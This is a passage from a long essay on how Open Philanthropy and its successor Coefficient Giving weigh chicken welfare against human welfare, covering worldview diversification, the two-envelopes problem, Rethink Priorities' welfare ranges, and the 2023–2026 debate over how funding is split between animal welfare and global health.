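The average depends on the unit, which is the two-envelopes problem again. Karnofsky's "comparison method A" uses an improved human life as the unit. An improved chicken life is worth more than 1% of that on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centric view. A probability of just over 10% for the animal-inclusive view therefore gives a chicken more than 0.1% of a human's weight. That is ten times the 2016 break-even, so a great deal of money would go to animals. "Comparison method B" uses an improved chicken life as the unit. An improved human life is worth fewer than 100 of these on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. A probability of just over 10% for the human-centric view then has practically the same effect as certainty, and the money goes to people.

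Karnofsky found method A more intuitive, because more seems to be at stake in the world if animals matter, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it. St. Jules's later defence of the human unit helps little here, because Karnofsky's human-centric view doesn't depend on how much a chicken suffers.

He also argues that averaging is unfair to people who hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates. Under the default approach, they must put a probability on their distrust, multiply it by a speculative moral weight, and accept whatever radical conclusion follows. Karnofsky calls this "question-begging" because it assesses their objection using the method they object to. He could not think of a procedure that would be fair both to the possibility that they are right and to the possibility that they are wrong. The point seems correct, but an animal advocate can similarly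 complain that giving chickens a weight of zero because nobody can estimate their weight settles the matter without evidence.

A more practical worry is that averaging would probably commit Open Philanthropy to something very close to the animal-inclusive view. In 2018 very few organisations both worked on animal welfare and tried to help large numbers of animals per dollar, and Karnofsky expected the field to stay small and idiosyncratic even with more funding. He also wanted Open Philanthropy to influence how philanthropists in general choose their causes, and thought its chances of doing so would "fall greatly" if it worked only on animals. This is a reason for restraint even if chickens have a high moral weight, so it isn't evidence of what the weight is.

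His last objection is the "outlier opportunities" principle. If a funder can do a huge and unusual amount of good according to one plausible worldview by giving up a modest and ordinary amount according to another, it should do so. Karnofsky illustrates this with a hypothetical $100 million to be divided between cage-free reforms and GiveWell's top charities:

- The reforms improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar. At a weight of 0.5%, that is equivalent to 5 human-years.
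- The charities improve one human-year by the same amount for every $500, so the reforms are 2,500 times as cost-effective.
- A rare chance then comes up to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, perhaps by funding a treatment for a rare disease that nobody else will pay for.

The rare chance yields 2 human-years per dollar, about 1,000 times as much as the usual charities but less than half as much as the reforms. A funder that averages would turn it down. Karnofsky sees a strong intuitive case for taking it, since it uses only 1% of the money and leaves the reforms almost fully funded.

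Many readers will probably share the intuition, but it supports only an occasional exception for something extraordinary. In this example, the ordinary human charities lose by a factor of 2,500, so a standing budget for them needs a further argument. Karnofsky suggests that the first money spent on any worldview may itself be an outlier opportunity, because it pays for staff and the best grants, though he calls this "highly debatable" in any specific case.

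### Who decides the size of the buckets?

The simplest scheme would give half the money to each view. Karnofsky considered this a useful starting point but called it "blunt and unprincipled". He also could not get a better answer from Muehlhauser's work. He reported that Muehlhauser was not comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at relative moral weights, which appeared seven months later. Staff would propose allocations and discuss their differences, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

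He expected that call to reflect several considerations. A worldview should get more money if it seems more likely to survive long reflection. It should also get more if more is at stake if it is correct, but it shouldn't take all the money the way it would under averaging. The people in his imagined negotiation might also have agreed to shift money towards whichever worldview turned out to have unusually good opportunities.

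Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained these "fairness agreements" in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave an extreme example. If an animal advocate and someone concerned only with humans made a deal in advance and then woke up in a world without animals, the advocate would hand over the money. Cotra liked the idea but was reluctant to rely on it much, because it depends on what the parties expected before they knew the facts. She said that there is a horrifying amount of suffering on factory farms, but that it is hard to say whether it is more than someone should have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Without such a prediction, nobody can tell whether the animal bucket should get extra money.

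In 2018, Karnofsky expected to recommend about 10% of all capital for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. This figure did not come from moral weights. He felt he would fall short of his own standards if he gave little or nothing to known, outstanding ways of helping the less fortunate. He thought less than 1% would clearly be too small and more than 50% clearly too large, and admitted he had no highly satisfying explanation of why the allocation mattered.

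Karnofsky also acknowledged that discomfort played a role. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), he said that valuing a chicken's experience at 1% of a human's implies spending everything on chickens, and that valuing it at 0.001% implies spending everything on people. The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) records a similar exchange with the journalist Ezra Klein, who is vegan and still disliked hearing the 1% figure. If Open Philanthropy declared a value for chickens and moved all its money to farm animals, Karnofsky told Klein, "That would make me uncomfortable." He was nervous about departing too far from what the rest of the world thinks, but he also thought that people who just follow the norms of their time often look monstrous later. He said that a funder could be the world's largest supporter of farm animal welfare with 10% of its budget, and would not have missed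 the opportunity if future generations decided that chickens had mattered all along.

Alexander Berger, then Karnofsky's co-chief executive, defended the compromise in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing in clear and direct ways* (2021). He said that the internal logic of a cause can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", but that a funder can act on some of it without acting on all of it. Wiblin suggested that nobody had found a rigorous philosophical justification for this. Berger replied that he trusts philosophy "a little bit less" and doesn't consider the lack of a justification a devastating objection. When Wiblin asked why there should be only three worldviews, Berger had no first-principles answer. He preferred a small number because a funder that diversifies at every choice reproduces the variety of the world and has no perspective of its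 own. He imagined that economic growth might one day get its own share of the money, and gave 20% as a "totally made up" figure.

Diversification mostly moves the judgment about moral weight into the size of the buckets. It also makes the budget less sensitive to small changes in that judgment, which is an advantage when the numbers are guesses. Under a single metric, raising a chicken's weight from just below the break-even point to just above it can redirect the whole near-termist budget, whereas a funder using buckets can respond to a little more confidence in the animal-inclusive view by making its bucket a little bigger. But a made-up 20% share is no better grounded than a made-up moral weight, and it is harder for an outsider to dispute because it combines moral opinions with staffing, reputation and unease.

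Fixed budgets also have a drawback that does not depend on how much moral weight chickens have. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that if each cause gets the same budget every year, the funder's choices imply different exchange rates between causes from one year to the next. Suppose that in the first year, moving $1 million from hens to people would give up 1 million hen-years and gain 5,000 human-years. In the second year, the opportunities for hens are better, and moving $1 million the other way would give up 2,000 human-years and gain 3 million hen-years. Making both moves would yield a net gain of 2 million hen-years and 3,000 human-years. A funder with fixed budgets makes neither move and misses both gains.

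Sempere acknowledges that trading between buckets could fix this, but he dislikes that the exchange rate would then depend on how well each side bargains. He would rather the funder estimate how much it values each outcome. He also concedes that current methods can't do this across causes, and that estimates for animal welfare are at an early stage.

A reader commenting on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* replied that the same waste occurs under a single worldview with a fixed annual budget, and that letting each bucket save or borrow across years would solve it. The reader was warier of loans between buckets, which exist partly to guard against one worldview being badly wrong. People who grow more alarmed about their own cause every year could keep borrowing from the animal bucket and never repay it.

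Sempere gave a more extreme example in the same discussion, in which every animal except one koala dies and a funder with an animal budget spends all of it on the koala. Another commenter replied that this confuses a worldview with a cause. Open Philanthropy's bucket is animal-inclusive, and someone who holds that view also cares about people, so they would spend the money on people once that did more good. This is a fair reading of Karnofsky's scheme, but it means that whoever manages the bucket needs a moral weight for the koala to know when to switch.

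## The dispute since 2023 over chickens and global health

Deciding the size of Karnofsky's animal bucket still required some view of moral weight, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy paid for research that might supply one. It recommended $315,500 over two years for Rethink Priorities. Muehlhauser was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy thought the results might help it "prioritize across causes" and update the assumptions behind worldview diversification. Rethink spent about $603,000 more on the subject from unrestricted funds and individual donations, so the grant covered roughly a third of the cost.

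### From traits to welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities wanted to express changes in animal welfare in a unit that global health funders already use, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. Averting one DALY is equivalent to saving a year of healthy human life. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* sets out four assumptions that make the task manageable: utilitarianism is true, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare (hedonism), pleasures and pains of equal intensity matter equally, and a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it. Under these assumptions, the comparison depends on how intense an animal's feelings can get. Rethink calls the distance between a species' best and worst states at a given time its *welfare range*.

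Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the team started from theories of what feelings are for, such as helping an animal learn or weigh its options. If those theories are right, animals with more complex decisions, concepts or emotions may have more intense feelings. The team searched the research on 11 farmed species for over 90 traits that might indicate such complexity, from parental care to the ability to suppress a learned response. A lack of research on a trait counted against the animal. The team then fed the findings into several models, combined the results by simulation, and adjusted them for how fast each species' experience might run and for the probability that the species feels anything.

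These are some of the welfare ranges that Rethink Priorities published, with humans at 1:

| | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

Bob Fischer, who wrote up the results, calls them "placeholders", though he considers them the best available. The team found the ranking of bees above salmon implausible but knew of no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary. Fischer also says the chicken figure doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because it compares the intensity of experiences at a given moment, and people live much longer than chickens. But lifespan makes no difference when a funder compares a year of better conditions for a hen with a year of human life.

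Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50, a chicken's range is a tenth as wide, from −5 to 5, and leaving a cage moves a hen from −2.5 to −1.25. A healthy human year is worth 50, so 40 hen-years of this improvement equal one healthy human year. With Rethink's median estimate of a chicken's welfare range, it takes about 12. The size of the improvement is illustrative, since the project did not estimate how badly off caged hens are.

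*Weighing Animal Worth*, a 2023 forum post, raised the worry that most people who study animals' moral weight already cared a lot about animals before they began. Rethink's co-chief executive, who did none of the research, replied that he had started out valuing a human year at about 300 chicken-years and had ended up, to his surprise, at about three. The post's author suspected that even 300 was unusually favourable to chickens, and hoped that sceptics would produce their own weights. Those weights would be a better test of whether prior views affect the results than researchers' memories of what they used to believe.

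### Simnegar's case

In November 2023 Ariel Simnegar, who had no connection with Open Philanthropy, asked why Rethink's results had not changed Open Philanthropy's budget. Simnegar's *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023) started from Grilo's estimate, based on Rethink's median for chickens, that the average cage-free campaign was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next dollar did only a tenth as much good as the average one, the campaigns would still be 100 times as cost-effective.

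Simnegar then looked for a moral view that would reverse this result. Someone who prefers the human charities needs discounts that multiply to 1,000. The campaigns still come out ahead if pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters, so rejecting hedonism isn't enough. They also stay ahead, by a factor of ten, if a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as a unit of a chicken's.

Simnegar found such large discounts hard to defend. Patients with chronic muscle and joint pain have said they would accept a one-in-five chance of death for a cure, which suggests that pain matters a lot. Simnegar also argued that if Danes turned out to descend from a different species of hominid, that wouldn't justify caring about them 1,000 times less.

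These arguments are effective against a thousandfold discount, but the real gap between spending on chickens and spending on global health may be smaller. If the next dollar for chickens does a tenth as much good as the average one, the gap is a hundredfold, and the hundredfold bonus for humans makes the two equal.

By Simnegar's count, animals had received an average of 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-termist funding each year. Simnegar wanted this to rise over several years towards a majority, and argued that worldview diversification did not forbid it. Open Philanthropy had, after all, given most of its long-term-future money to reducing risks from AI in three recent years, and that cause was controversial too. If the organisation disagreed, Simnegar asked it to answer three questions:

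1. How much weight does it place on pleasure and pain, as opposed to other goods?
2. How much more does it value a unit of human welfare than a unit of an animal's, just because the former is human, and how does it derive the figure?
3. How would its views have to change for it to prioritise animal welfare within near-termist giving?

### Open Philanthropy's reply

Emily Oehlsen, who led the organisation's global health and wellbeing grantmaking and is now its president, replied under the post. She agreed that the organisation had shared little of its thinking. She wrote that animal and human grants each had their own rough "bar" to clear, and that staff tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within each area, not between them. The frameworks for the two areas allowed direct comparisons, but nobody had stress-tested them for consistency. She was unsure whether the organisation should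 equalise returns across the two areas, and planned to think more about it the next year.

Oehlsen also put the gap between the two areas "within one order of magnitude, not three", and considered a gap of that size well within the margin of error. She gave three reasons for the difference.

The first was that the best opportunities were already gone. The 2016 estimate of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on early successes in the United States. A 2019 analysis by Saulius Šimčikas estimated that campaigns affected 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar. Oehlsen thought the next animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in that analysis.

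The second concerned what she called the welfare range, meaning whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good. She said Grilo's calculation assumed a much wider range than Open Philanthropy did. By her reckoning, the 1,000 figure treats 0.85 years of better conditions for one hen as equal to a year of human life. Rethink's median alone cannot produce that result, because if the ranges are symmetrical and a chicken's is a third of a human's, moving a hen from her worst possible state to her best for a year is worth only two-thirds of a healthy human year. So the 1,000 figure seems to depend on counting suffering much more heavily than happiness. Grilo, apparently thinking she meant the width of the uncertainty, replied that he had used single estimates, not wide ranges.

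The third was moral weight. "We don't use Rethink's moral weights," Oehlsen wrote. She said Open Philanthropy's own weights were lower and "based in part on Luke Muehlhauser's past work", and that it might update them. When Simnegar asked for the numbers, Oehlsen declined to give them because the organisation was highly uncertain and she did not want people to read too much into them. She could not commit to a date for publishing more.

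The missing number can be partly worked out. Reducing the gap from 1,000 to 10 or less means dividing it by at least 100. The weaker opportunities account for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of at least 20 for the other two reasons. If moral weights accounted for all of that remainder, a chicken would count for about 0.017 of a human or less. This is close to the midpoint of Muehlhauser's 2018 range on a logarithmic scale, though that may be a coincidence. Open Philanthropy can't have taken a plain average from his work with the human as the unit, because that average is at least 1, which is higher than Rethink's figure.

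Oehlsen did not directly answer any of the three questions, and did not say whether her tenfold gap favored animals or people. One commenter assumed it favored animals, and asked why Open Philanthropy then spent about six times as much on people. The commenter argued that uncertainty might justify an even split, but that it was a strange reason to give six times as much to the option that looks worse.

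An uneven budget can be justified if one cause can absorb more money, but Oehlsen's estimate was for the next dollar, so it should already reflect that. If that dollar did more good for animals, only something like worldview diversification could justify keeping the split unchanged. Grilo acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had not accepted the goal of equal returns. He pointed out that it had opened six new areas focused on people in the previous few years, which suggested that it could have expanded its animal work if it had wanted to.

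Oehlsen said the organisation would probably change its allocation if it became confident both that returns should be equal and that they differed greatly. It would give staff plenty of notice first.

### The elephant and the fruit fly

Another commenter was puzzled that Open Philanthropy had paid for Rethink's research and then apparently given it no weight. The researcher Carl Shulman, speaking only for himself, replied that research can be worth funding even if it barely changes the funder's mind, and explained why Rethink's research had not changed his own.

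Shulman objected that Rethink had effectively settled the result by using the human as its unit, which is the two-envelopes problem again. He compared an elephant with a fruit fly. Pleasure and pain adjust perhaps millions of times as many computations in the elephant's brain as in the fly's, and moral weight might grow with that number. Suppose the ratio is a million, and there is a 1% chance that moral weight is proportional to it. If the fly is the unit, this possibility alone makes the elephant worth 10,000 flies. But it adds almost nothing to the fly's value when the elephant is the unit, so that value depends almost entirely on the other theories. With the elephant as the unit, even someone 99% sure that weight is proportional to computation would give the fly a hundredth of the elephant's weight, provided the remaining 1% treats them as equals.

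Shulman thought the same reasoning could make thermostats, single neurons or even electrons outweigh insects. He considered Rethink's conclusions "predetermined and uninformative". He thought larger minds had much more expected welfare than small ones, so giant AI minds could have more than humans. He later warned that it could be a moral catastrophe to treat a highly integrated AI with billions of bodies as if it had only a tiny fraction of the welfare that the same computations would have if they were run separately.

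Rethink replied that it had considered the two-envelopes problem at length and still thought its approach worth developing, though it was willing to look again. It argued that more neurons might allow more intense pain, but might also bring intelligence that makes intense pain less necessary. Taking all such hypotheses into account, it thought elephants and flies might differ by a few orders of magnitude, but perhaps not five or six. Rethink wanted to avoid "being mugged" by whichever unlikely hypothesis implied the largest difference.

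This worry is reasonable, but using the human as the unit only limits the influence of hypotheses in which humans matter far more than other animals. A remote chance that shrimp matter a thousand times as much as people would still dominate the average.

The unit matters less for chickens, as Shulman said. As an illustration, Grilo gave a one-twelfth chance to the theory that welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, which makes a human worth 389 chickens, and the other eleven-twelfths to Rethink's median. A chicken is then worth 0.305 humans if the unit is the human and 0.028 if it is the chicken. Switching from the human to the chicken as the unit would cut Simnegar's figure of 1,000 to somewhat under 100. Grilo proposed using the geometric mean, which gives 0.223 with either unit. Shulman replied that the same trick could show that a single person weighs nearly as much as humanity,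 by averaging total mass with eleven measures of mass per person.

Shiller (2024) gave a fuller defence in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*. Like St. Jules, Shiller argues that people know how bad their own pain is, whichever theory about brains is correct. Rethink assumed hedonism throughout and used neurons or behaviour only as evidence of how much an animal feels. Its uncertainty was therefore about facts, so taking an average makes sense. However, Shiller advises caution about very distant species and would not simply extend the method to non-biological systems, so the defence does not cover Shulman's AI minds.

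Lukas Finnveden objected that using humans as the unit leads to predictable losses. He imagined someone who has forgotten what every feeling is like and must choose between helping a human and helping an alien, who might matter half as much as the human, equally or twice as much. With no reason to prefer either, this person would accept a penny to help the human. After feeling something again, they would take their own experience as the unit and pay two pennies to help the alien instead.

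Shiller answered that no sensible starting beliefs would keep those odds the same regardless of how strong human feelings turned out to be, unless they favoured the alien from the start. This seems right, but it means the answer depends on what someone should have believed before knowing what pain is like, and Rethink's models don't include an estimate of that.

Despite his criticism, Shulman preferred animal work to Open Philanthropy's other global health and wellbeing grants at the margin. Open Philanthropy supplied a large share of the world's money for the most effective farm animal work but only a small share of global aid, so he expected an extra dollar to go further for animals.

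### The next $100 million

Simnegar built on this agreement in October 2024, when the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare or global health. In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar (2024) observed that most earlier critics still favoured spending the next dollar on animals. One preferred neuron counts to Rethink's method and still estimated that animal charities did about ten times as much good per dollar. Simnegar also wrote that the details behind Open Philanthropy's estimates "remain unknown".

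The philosopher Richard Chappell had argued that saving human lives might compete with helping animals if we count reliable long-run effects such as economic growth. Simnegar doubted that these effects are clearly good, since the number of farmed fish had grown nearly tenfold since 1990. Besides, a funder who wanted growth would probably not choose GiveWell's charities, because GiveWell looks for the cheapest immediate benefits.

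One reader found the point about growth "chilling", because it seemed to count against helping poor countries develop. Simnegar replied that growth was probably still good overall, and that $100 million was only about 0.02% of annual American philanthropy. With trillions to give, Simnegar would spend much of it on global poverty.

Another commenter questioned whether small animal groups could use so much money. Buying more malaria nets has fairly predictable effects, but a campaign group that expands may run out of companies willing to negotiate, or become large enough to provoke the meat industry. This is the best reason to doubt the case for this sum, since Simnegar's figures came mostly from campaigns that had already succeeded.

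### The money since then

Some animal causes lost support in the meantime. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, June 2024) announced that the foundation was leaving several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. A commenter on the announcement listed wild animals and all invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, among these areas. Berger added that Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds could be moral patients, a question staff had wanted to explore.

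Coefficient Giving greatly increased its funding for global health. By late 2025 it had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It raised this to $1 billion in July, and in November it added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. These commitments add up to the $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 that Reid reports. For comparison, GiveWell committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

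The reasons are mostly about timing. Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to have much more money for global health soon, so it wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow. It also thinks advanced AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for such giving later. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) adds that GiveWell's programmes have good evidence and can easily use more money. Berger also counts them as modest further worldview diversification, while Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness bar already covers this. Neither announcement compares these grants with helping animals.

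The July announcement said that Coefficient Giving wanted its bar for global health grants to match GiveWell's, because if the bars differed it would be "leaving impact on the table". Simnegar had asked for the same reasoning to apply to comparisons between people and chickens. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that the organisation has tried to equalise returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that it still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews.

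Berger says in the same letter that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, that its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, and that nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. He gives no total for farm animal welfare, and no public figure for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 17% share has risen or fallen. Funding for animals would have to be about $205 million this year to keep that share against the 2026 GiveWell money alone.

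Coefficient Giving also appears to have published no moral weights, or method for deriving them, since Oehlsen's reply. A rough comparison is still possible because the July announcement sets the bar for health grants at $100 per year of healthy life. If animal grants still improve a fifth as many chicken-years per dollar as in Šimčikas's range, $100 improves between 180 and 2,400 chicken-years. Using Rethink's illustrative improvement for a hen leaving a cage, that is worth between 15 and 200 years of healthy human life at Rethink's median weight for a chicken, or between 0.8 and 10 years at a weight of 0.017.
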